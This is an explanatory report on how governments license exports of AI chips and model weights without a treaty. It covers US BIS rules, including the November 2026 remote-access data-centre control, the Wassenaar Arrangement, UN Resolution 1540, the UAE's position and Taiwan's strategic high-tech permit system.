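# Verifying national export licensing of AI chips and model weights without a treaty

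## What export licensing is, and what it means to stand outside a treaty

Export licensing requires exporters to get government permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A licence, which some states call a permit, allows a named item to go to a named user for a named purpose. Governments license exports of weapons and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as lasers, machine tools and navigation equipment. Several governments now also license exports of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence, and for a time the United States had a rule for the trained models themselves.

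No arms-control treaty covers AI chips or AI models. Every control on their export is national law or, in the European Union, a common list that national authorities apply. No international inspectorate checks whether a government follows its own rules or whether the chips end up where the exporter said they would. Several places that make, host or ship the chips, including Taiwan, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), are also outside one or more of the international bodies that deal with other sensitive trade. Anyone assessing how well their licensing works has to piece together scattered evidence.

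### What the controls cover

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and B300 are examples. Regulators define the chips by performance because product names change every year. The US measure, which the EU also uses, is total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

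The version of the EU's list that took effect on 20 November 2026 covers integrated circuits with a TPP of at least 6,000, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they are designed for data centres and have a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 and 800 square millimetres of this silicon has a density of 6.0 and needs a licence, but with 820 square millimetres its density would be about 5.85 and this entry would not cover it.

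Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. A January 2025 US rule included an export control on certain weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, deleted that control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

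BIS says it controls the chips to keep certain foreign actors from using computing power based on US technology against US national security and foreign policy. The chips are dual-use, meaning the same processor can analyse hospital scans or help to design a weapon, and the hardware does not determine which. A licence therefore has to cover users and purposes as well as the items themselves.

An object can also change users without moving. Data centres rent out computing power, and BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover such renting because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS's interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in force since 19 November 2026, makes a large exception to that advice.

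### The life of a licence

Export licensing begins with a control list. The EU's has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. The US list gives each type of item a code, and advanced AI chips and the equipment containing them fall mainly under codes 3A090 and 4A090. An exporter must apply for a licence to export a listed item, and a catch-all control may also require one for an unlisted item if the user or the intended use is of concern.

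In the application, the exporter tells officials what the item is, how many units will go, who will receive them and what for. Some applications require much more. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule on exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), an applicant must certify that the customer has sufficient security procedures, that US supply of the product is sufficient, and that making chips for China will not take foundry capacity from US buyers. The applicant must also identify the customer's remote users in certain countries, and have a third party in the United States test the chip's performance before export. The test is an independent check on the product, but the statements about the customer come from the exporter, who has an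 interest in the sale.

Officials then decide. The secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control grouping of 42 states, lists the usual considerations in the WTO's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods*: the destination, the security situation in its region, the sensitivity of the item, the credentials of the end user and the stated end use. Officials often start from a standing policy as well. Before January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for H200-class chips for China; the new rule moved them to case-by-case review. The chips needed a licence before and after the change, but the chance of getting one changed, so someone who reads only the list of controlled items learns little about what a government lets through.

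An approved licence usually carries conditions, most commonly that the buyer will not re-export the goods (send them on to a third country) and will use them only as declared. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (Rautenbach and Kumar) describes the certificate that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires an exporting state to obtain when it sends the less dangerous listed chemicals to a country outside the convention. The recipient state certifies that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be re-exported. It also gives their types, quantities and end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. An AI-chip licence can require much the same information. Someone still has to check on site that the recipient is keeping the promises in such a certificate.

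Customs officers can compare the shipment with the licence at the border. After that, the exporting state can't tell where the goods are or how they are used unless it carries out an end-use check, which is a visit or inquiry to confirm that the declared user has the item and is using it for the declared purpose. The state keeps a record of the item, the quantity, the parties and the stated purpose. If the goods turn up elsewhere, an investigator can use that record to prove diversion, which is the movement of an item to a user, place or purpose that its licence or the law does not allow. The final step is a criminal or civil penalty, if the authorities find a breach and choose to pursue it.

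### Treaties with inspectors

States have made very different kinds of promises to one another about sensitive trade, and calling them all "regimes" can hide the differences. The strongest kind is a treaty with inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, member states declare their relevant plants and their trade in listed chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends its own staff to check. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

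A state that declines inspections by staying out of such a treaty can lose access to part of the market. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2019) notes that members may not trade chemicals from the two more dangerous schedules with non-members. A supplier of AI chips may set conditions, but no treaty obliges it to.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

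A supplier arrangement is looser than a treaty. It is a political understanding among exporting states about what to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the one for conventional arms and dual-use goods. It succeeded COCOM, the Cold War committee that coordinated controls on East-West trade, and started work in 1996 with 33 participating states and a small secretariat in Vienna.

Participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list of more than 1,000 items, which includes categories for electronics and for computers. Under the arrangement's founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), each state undertakes to control everything on both lists but alone decides whether to allow a given transfer. France, Russia and Ukraine stated in a footnote that they regard the dual-use list as a reference list to help in selecting goods.

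Beyond the lists, the main tool is a system of notices about exports to states outside the arrangement. For ordinary dual-use items, a participant reports its refusals in bulk twice a year. For items on the sensitive list, it reports each refusal separately, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60, and gives the consignee, the end user, the stated end use and the reason for refusal. It also reports in bulk the sensitive exports it has allowed.

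A refusal by one state does not bind the others. If one participant refuses to export a sensitive item to a buyer, a second participant may still approve essentially the same order. Its only duty, if the refusal is less than three years old, is to tell all the other participants within the same 30 to 60 days. The procedure makes undercutting visible to 42 governments, which can then dispute it among themselves.

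Verification means gathering evidence, beyond the checked party's own word, of whether that party is keeping a rule. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no verification in this sense, because its founding text does not provide for inspections or for testing whether participants' notices are complete and true. Participants keep all of the information confidential among themselves, so a state outside the arrangement cannot learn from it that a participant has refused a licence for goods bound for that state.

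Wassenaar decides by consensus, so any one participant can block a new entry, including one for AI chips. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto blocked several proposed additions and that the EU and a growing number of states adopted the controls on their own. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) lists advanced computing circuits among the items the EU added in September 2025. The EU put these chips in a separate series of entries because Wassenaar had not agreed to control them, and extended the series to the lower performance band in November 2026.

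The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to its controls on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, but does not mention AI chips. Wassenaar also controls high-performance computers, under rules it updated in 2022, and these may cover some servers full of AI chips. The chips themselves, as the US and the EU now define them, appear to have no agreed entry on the Wassenaar control list. If so, a participant that refuses an export licence for one does not have to notify the others.

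### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council can bind states that never signed a treaty. It did so on 28 April 2004 with *Resolution 1540*, adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose obligations where it finds a threat to peace. The resolution aims chiefly to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the missiles and other systems that deliver them, away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Its third paragraph also requires all states to maintain controls on the export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export of related materials, along with end-user controls and penalties for breaches. According to the WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls*, this duty applies to every UN member, regardless of which treaties it has joined.

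Each state chooses its own control list, however, and the resolution does not name AI chips. One could argue that it covers some of them anyway, because it defines related materials to include equipment and technology on a national control list "which could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the weapons in question. An AI chip on a state's own list, bought to run simulations for a warhead, seems to fit that definition. This argument does not establish a general duty to license AI chips, because it applies only if the state has listed the chip or some treaty or arrangement covers it. It also does not extend to other reasons governments control computing power, such as conventional military use or surveillance.

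Resolution 1540 already requires almost every state to have a working export-control system of some kind, with a licensing authority, border checks and penalties. States report on these systems to a committee of the UN Security Council, though the committee's summaries do not measure compliance. A government that decides to license AI chips can use the system it should already have.

### Who is outside what

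The table gives the position of eight places that matter to the chip trade or to the comparison with older treaties.

| | NPT | Chemical Weapons Convention | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Ratified as the Republic of China; not in the count of parties | Not a party | No |
| Israel | Not a party | Signed, not ratified | No |
| India | Not a party | Party | Yes |
| Pakistan | Not a party | Party | No |
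| Singapore | Party | Party | No |
| Malaysia | Party | Party | No |
| UAE | Party | Party | No |
| China | Party, as a nuclear-weapon state | Party | No |

The last column follows the member list in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*. In 2019 the OPCW named only four states outside the chemical convention: Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan. A 2024 OPCW paper, reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), names the same four. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2024, lists India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan as outside the nuclear treaty. Taiwan is hard to place in any such table because most states do not recognise it, and the Acronym Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2004) leaves it out of the total of parties. Taiwan is not a UN member either, so even Resolution 1540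 does not bind it as it binds the other seven.

"Outside" can mean three things. It can mean outside a major treaty, as India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the NPT. Such a state has declined a set of obligations about weapons, which is weak evidence of how it treats computer hardware. It can also mean outside Wassenaar, as every place in the table is except India. These governments don't help write the shared lists or receive the notices, but they can copy the published lists into their own law. Finally, it can mean outside a treaty on AI chips, which is as true of the United States and the Netherlands as of Pakistan, because no such treaty exists.

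Membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor guide to how well a state controls chips, so each state's licensing system has to be assessed separately. India is a member and has committed to control the items on the agreed lists, but those lists don't seem to include AI chips as such. Singapore is not a member, but its licensing might still be stricter than India's.

### What there is to check, and who is asking

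Checking a licensing system comes down to three questions:

1. Is the law in place?
2. Does the licensing office decide as the law says?
3. Do the goods stay with the licensed user?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A government can publish a model statute and then approve every application from a favoured company. It can also decide each case with care and still lose control of the chips a month later, when the buyer's warehouse secretly ships them on. Anyone can read a published law, but licensing decisions sit in government files that hold commercial secrets, and outsiders usually see only totals, if that. Checking where the goods are means tracking thousands of small objects in private buildings. For rented computing, the third question must also cover who uses the chips, since they may sit exactly where the licence puts them while somebody else uses them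 from abroad.

How much an inquirer can find out depends on who it is. The state has the most access because it can read its own files and send its own officers to a data centre. But it also has reasons not to investigate thoroughly if the data centres bring in investment or a finding of diversion would embarrass it.

The supplier state, whose law controls the chip at its origin, has less access than the host state but more leverage, because it can make future sales conditional on answers to its questions. BIS has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export-control status among the possible consequences for such countries. A host state that wants more chips therefore has a reason to give the supplier some access,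 even though no treaty requires it.

A third state, such as a neighbour or rival of the host that is worried about what the chips will be used to train, is in the weakest position. It can read the host's statute, but it cannot withhold a licence, has no right of inspection, and does not see the notices unless it belongs to Wassenaar.

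## How United States chip licensing reaches into other countries

The United States is the main supplier of AI chips, and its export law still applies to them after they leave the country. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia may need permission from the US government to receive a server, sell it to another local company or rent it to a new customer. Data centres therefore have to satisfy US rules as well as any licensing rules of their host state.

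### Which chips the law covers, and where

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The present chip controls date from 7 October 2022, when BIS amended the regulations to cover advanced computing chips, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The US control list covers these chips under entry 3A090 and equipment containing them under 4A090. Entries ending in ".z" cover products that contain a covered chip and are already controlled for another reason, such as encryption.

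BIS calculates a chip's TPP from the manufacturer's performance figures. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length. A multiply-accumulate operation counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, or about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers (2 × 495 × 16 is roughly 15,800). TPP does not include memory, so the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 despite having more memory. Anyone with the data sheet can repeat the calculation, which makes TPP easier to check than most other parts of the system.

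Most of these chips are made outside the United States. US law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. The version for advanced computing applies worldwide, and BIS kept it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip covered by the rule stays covered when a foreign manufacturer builds it into a board or a server, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). Such a chip can be made in Taiwan, built into a server in a third country and installed in a Thai data centre without entering the United States, and each sale along the way may still need a US licence.

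The regulations cover re-exports and "in-country transfers", which are changes of user or use inside a single foreign country, even if the hardware doesn't move. If the owner of a Thai data centre switches its chips to a use that requires a licence, BIS treats the switch as a transfer, and the owner has to apply for a licence.

Some controls depend only on the destination, while others apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that such a user or use is highly probable, so an exporter who ignores obvious warning signs can still be liable.

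### H200-class chips for China

China is the main target of the controls, but the move to case-by-case review in January 2026 gave it a legal route to H200-class chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) excludes Nvidia's B200 from that route. The B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000, more than twice the H200's. BIS still presumes it will deny license applications for direct sales of chips above the limit.

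The text filed with the Federal Register caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the shipments of that product to US customers for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. The independent test in the United States applies to every shipment.

Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. BIS can calculate the cap from the seller's shipping records, although outsiders rarely see sales figures for one product by destination. The test can confirm what the chips are but not who will use them. To confirm that the buyer prevents prohibited parties from using the chips, US officials would need access to the buyer's records in China after delivery.

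### Licences for five more countries

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent time on chips in another country, or have someone divert chips through that country to China. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among the top importers of advanced US chips, according to the National Law Review, which attributes the rise mainly to data centres that served Chinese customers and partly to probable diversion. Import figures alone cannot separate the two, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia and a chip that someone later smuggles from Malaysia to China both count as Malaysian imports.

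The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, adds a licence requirement for chips going to five countries and a worldwide control on data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the bureau never enforced. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and controlled some model weights.

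The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Until November, BIS had enforced a destination-based licence requirement for advanced chips only for certain country groups of concern, which did not include these five. BIS now considers their risk of diversion unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

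Officials review applications for the five case by case. They consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the host country's own export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. A host country's licensing therefore affects how many chips its companies can get, but the criteria leave the judgement to US officials, so a government that tightens its law has no guarantee that they will approve more applications.

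Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States do not need the five-country licence if the supplier reports each transaction. Each report lists the parties and their parent companies, the destination and any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Suppliers must file by the first business day of the following month. The first reports were due on 1 December 2026, according to the law firm Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Suppliers send the reports to BIS, not to the government of the country where the chips are. The reports give BIS a list of who should have which chips, which an officer could use in an end-use check.

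### The position of the United Arab Emirates

Law firms disagree about whether the November rule changed anything for the UAE. Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement there, with an exception for preapproved entities. But BIS's summary of the rule lists only the five countries above, and the UAE requirement existed before the rule.

Before July 2026 the UAE was in Country Group D:4, and advanced chips going there needed a licence. On 14 July BIS published a rule that moved it to Country Group A:5, which is generally for close allies. The move would normally have ended the licence requirement, but BIS kept it for every recipient not on a new list of approved entities, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains. The list includes UAE government agencies, eight US companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and two Emirati companies, G42 and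 Core42.

The two Emirati companies have temporary approval that ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). Other private companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them through an advisory opinion, a process that the National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls "undefined".

Holland & Knight's description of the exception matches this July arrangement, so the November rule most likely restated an existing requirement. The rule did change one thing for the UAE, because the control on data centres applies there as it does elsewhere. An approved Emirati company can import chips for general use without a licence, but its supplier needs one if the company plans to rent enough of them to Chinese customers.

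### Twelve million TPP

The data-centre control applies when an exporter knows that chips are going to a data centre abroad that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted-country companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in question. A restricted-country company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the states under a US arms embargo. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 destinations in that group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as a restricted-country company, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

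An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them, or 95 servers with eight chips each, are just enough to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000, so it takes only 223 chips, or four of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, the permitted number of chips falls as chips improve.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. But that limit counted a year's shipments to a customer, whereas the new threshold counts the computing power that restricted-country companies can use.

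An operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and workloads as a single pool, including over digital links. Whether to count several customers separately or together is less clear. BIS describes computing power that goes to "an entity", whereas WilmerHale describes counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s, counting them separately gives 4.7 million TPP per company, well under the threshold, but counting them together gives 14.2 million. A cautious exporter would count them together.

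This control also applies to US companies that run data centres abroad, even in the five countries where they can receive chips without a destination licence. It does not cover data centres inside the United States. Chips installed there have never left the country, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover a Chinese company that rents them. Some Chinese demand could therefore move from Malaysia to the United States, where US authorities at least have direct legal power over the operator.

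Another exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media companies. It applies only if the customer uses the computing power exclusively for this purpose and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The same processors can do both kinds of work, so the report's accuracy depends on how much the supplier knows about what its customer runs.

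### Chips that are already installed

The control still applies after delivery. If an operator starts supplying more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies, it needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original import. An exporter who ships without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty in writing, so the operator cannot easily claim ignorance if BIS later finds a breach.

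Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS states that they otherwise "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift for them. The preamble and the regulation may also conflict over recommender systems. According to Katten, their operators may continue for 90 days and then need a licence under the preamble, but the regulation exempts them.

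Officials will decide these applications case by case. For the newest chips, this policy is softer than the one for direct sales. A Chinese company that wants to buy B300s faces a presumption of refusal, but if a Malaysian data centre applies to rent it the same chips, officials will consider the application on its merits. The amount of computing power the rule withholds will depend on decisions that outsiders cannot yet see.

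### What an exporter has to find out

BIS has no officers in most of the world's data centres, and it has passed much of the checking to the companies that sell the hardware. Under a note to the regulation, the exporter should find out from the data centre how it checks its own customers, and be able to give BIS that information. Those checks must show whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter has knowledge of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the problem before shipping.

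The inquiry may also have to cover customers from unrestricted countries. Holland & Knight explains that the control applies to such a customer if it trains AI models for a company from a restricted country, helps train them or provides models to such a company. Suppose a French start-up rents 800 H100s in Norway to train a model and then supplies it to a firm in Shanghai. The company that sold the servers would have no contract with the start-up and might never have heard of it, but it could need a licence if it knew of the arrangement.

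Under an older control, BIS has since October 2023 required a licence for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. BIS now says these words have always covered a data centre where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the total computing power. This control has no 12-million threshold. The table applies both tests to four invented data centres in a country where chips need no destination licence. Each data centre has one Chinese customer and only H100s.

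| Data centre | Chips the customer rents | TPP | Share of total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips at one site | 800 | 12.7 million | 8% | Licence needed under the new control |
| 2,000 chips at one site | 700 | 11.1 million | 35% | No licence needed under either control |
| 2,000 chips at two linked sites | 400 at each | 12.7 million | 40% | Licence needed under the new control |
| 100 chips at one site | 60 | 0.9 million | 60% | Licence needed under the older control, as BIS reads it |

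To place a customer in the right row, the exporter needs to know who ultimately owns it, how many chips it can use, how large the data centre is and which other sites share the work. Ownership may be on a public register. The rest is in the operator's contracts and scheduling records, and the operator may have a reason to misreport it because it wants the chips. A dishonest operator can give the exporter false customer checks, and the exporter can do little to verify them from abroad. The duty to collect this information still has some value, because a false file is evidence in a later investigation, and an operator can no longer get chips without answering.

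Private contracts may strengthen the checks. Katten advises data-centre owners and lenders to forbid use or resale involving restricted countries, and to reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. Unlike the exporter's questionnaire, an audit right lets someone inspect the records in person. But whoever holds that right has a financial stake in the project.

### Chips that restricted-country companies design themselves

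A company that cannot buy or rent a chip may design one and pay a foreign foundry to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and the companies that package and test chips. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the foundry shows otherwise.

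The November rule removes two of the ways to do so for designers from the country groups of concern and from the five newly controlled countries. It also requires a licence for a controlled chip, whatever the destination, if BIS has neither "approved" nor "authorized" its designer. Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered in Taiwan can qualify as authorized but those headquartered in Israel cannot, and that Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless they are already approved. Treaty membership does not explain the difference, because Taiwan and Israel are both outside the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

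### Is renting out computing power an export?

The main legal objection to the data-centre control is that renting out computing power is a service, so BIS has nothing to license. BIS itself gave this advice in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar view of software that foreigners can use on a US server but cannot download.

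WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute on which BIS relies, allows every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS's support for the bill is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that it thought it lacked the power, since an agency may want a clear statute to protect a power it believes it already has.

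BIS replies that the new control is "a logical extension" of the existing ones. A restricted-country company already needed a licence to receive the chips, and the rule stops it from getting the same computing power remotely. This explains why BIS wants the control but does not show that the statute allows it. The rule's wording supports a better legal argument. The rule requires a licence for the export, re-export or transfer of hardware, and the customer's remote access is the end use that triggers the requirement. Export law has long restricted physical goods by end use.

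The argument works well for a new shipment, which physically crosses a border, but less well for chips that have already been in a data centre for two years. If the operator signs a Chinese customer, the hardware stays in place and keeps the same owner, so BIS can license the new contract only by calling it a transfer. A court that accepted the rule for new shipments might still reject it for these contracts.

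BIS's claim about the 2023 control is harder to reconcile with its earlier advice. If the words "for an entity" always covered a data centre's main remote customer, some operators have been in breach for three years without knowing it. BIS urges companies to disclose violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "contestable". BIS could answer that its advice concerned cloud computing in general, while the 2023 wording specifically covered advanced chips. But that wording did not expressly mention remote access, and companies had some reason to believe renting was lawful.

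### The objection to US law abroad

The Chinese government has long objected to what it calls "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of US law to govern dealings between foreigners outside the United States. The data-centre control is a clear example, because a Malaysian operator may need a US licence to rent chips made in Taiwan to a Chinese customer, even with no American party to the contract. If only states should regulate business on their own territory, Malaysia should decide whether to allow the rental.

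The US case rests on the American origin of the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the November rule as a way to prevent companies from circumventing existing restrictions through third countries. A supplier may attach conditions to what it sells, and a buyer who dislikes them can look elsewhere. This defence is strongest if the buyer knew the conditions before buying, and weaker if an operator bought chips before November 2026 and relied on the old advice about cloud services.

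The United States also cannot enforce the rule abroad as it would at home. Its officers need the host state's consent to inspect a data centre, and a foreign court may decline to collect a US fine. BIS's main threat is to withhold future chips, which matters a great deal to an operator that plans to expand but much less to one that has all the hardware it wants and does no business in the United States.

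## How states outside the arrangements license AI chips

US officers cannot inspect foreign warehouses on their own authority, so local customs officers and police, who apply their own country's law, are best placed to stop a diverted chip. Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia had export-licensing statutes long before the United States began to control AI chips. Legislators wrote those statutes with weapons technology in mind, and each government has since had to decide how those laws apply to processors used mostly by commercial customers.

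### Taiwan's export permit

Taiwan's *Foreign Trade Act* (1993) prohibits exporting "strategic high-tech" goods without authorization. The exporter must truthfully declare the intended use and the end user, and may not change either without permission. The International Trade Administration, part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, issues the permits. The ministry must publish the types of goods it controls and the regions it restricts.

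Taiwan belongs to none of the four main supplier arrangements (Wassenaar and its counterparts for missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological materials), but it copies their work. It adopted the EU's dual-use and military lists in January 2009, according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*. Taiwan has to keep updating these lists to stay current, and in November 2025 the ministry announced plans to add 18 items. The Taipei Times (2025) put them in three categories, none of which is AI chips: advanced 3D printing equipment, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers.

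Taiwanese officials have treated servers full of Nvidia chips as controlled goods, but it is not obvious which entry covers them. When an exporter tried to send 56 servers with B300 chips to Japan in 2026, the customs administration demanded a permit for strategic high-tech goods, according to United Daily News's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*. Officials may have relied on an older entry for high-performance computers, or on the catch-all control that Taiwan has had since January 2004. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) describes the shipment of such servers as a trade that Europe's export list does not cover, which would suggest that Taiwan's copy doesn't cover it either, but the EU had added advanced computing circuits to its list almost a year before that article appeared.

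To get a permit, an exporter must show who will use the goods and for what. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) accept either a certificate from the importing country's government or a written assurance from the foreign importer or end user. The written assurance is weaker evidence because it comes from the buyer.

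A Taiwanese export permit normally lasts six months, or two years for exports to countries that belong to all four supplier arrangements. Taiwan relies most on self-checking by the companies that ship most often. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme, a set of in-house checks on customers and shipments, can get a three-year permit that covers many countries and buyers. In return, they must send the ministry a review of the previous year by the end of each March. They may not need a permit for exports to the United States and Japan if the buyer is not on Taiwan's list of entities of concern.

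Taiwan's transit rule is narrower than its export rule. It applies to specified goods on their way to certain restricted areas, including goods stored in bonded warehouses and free trade ports. The owner needs a permission certificate from the exporting country's government and an assurance about the end use. All exporters and importers of strategic goods must keep their papers for five years and, if officials ask, account for where the goods ended up.

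Taiwan's list of entities of concern is public. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation* reports that it had more than 10,800 companies and people after an update in September 2025. The update added names from Pakistan, Iran, Mexico, mainland China and Yemen. An exporter must get approval before dealing with any listed entity, according to Law.asia, a legal news site. The list helps honest exporters screen customers, but it will not include a new trading company set up to receive a single shipment.

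### US chip controls under Taiwanese law

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act does not make it an offence to break another country's export controls. US rules matter in Taiwanese law only as a condition on permit applications. Under Article 17 of the ministry's regulations, anyone re-exporting controlled goods that came from abroad must submit the original exporting country's approval with the application for a Taiwanese permit, if that country's law requires its approval for re-export. A Taipei distributor that imported H100 servers from the United States and wants to sell them to a Thai company now generally needs a US licence, and its Taiwanese application is incomplete without one. If the distributor ships the servers anyway, its offence in Taiwan is exporting without a Taiwanese permit.

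Article 17 has two gaps. Holders of the three-year permit do not have to submit the foreign approval, although they must keep it for inspection. The article also applies to goods "imported from abroad", but a Taiwanese foundry makes many of these chips and Taiwanese factories build many of the servers. On a literal reading, the exporter of a server made entirely in Taiwan does not have to show the ministry a US licence, even if the foreign direct product rule requires one.

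The penalties depend on the destination. Article 27 of the act sets a prison term of up to five years for sending strategic goods to a restricted region without authorization, or for using imported goods to make weapons such as nuclear or biochemical arms. The maximum fine is now NT$3 million (about US$95,000), according to Law.asia and the sanctions-tracking site Global Sanctions. Unlicensed shipments to any other region carry only administrative penalties: a fine, a suspension of trading rights for up to a year, or the loss of the company's registration as an exporter.

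Shih (2012) reported in *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* that the Taiwanese government was about to remove criminal liability for unlicensed exports of strategic goods to China, except for 12 types of items related to chipmaking equipment. If that exemption from criminal liability still stands, sending AI servers to China without a permit is usually an administrative breach. Sending them to Japan without a permit is also usually an administrative breach, whatever happens to them afterwards.

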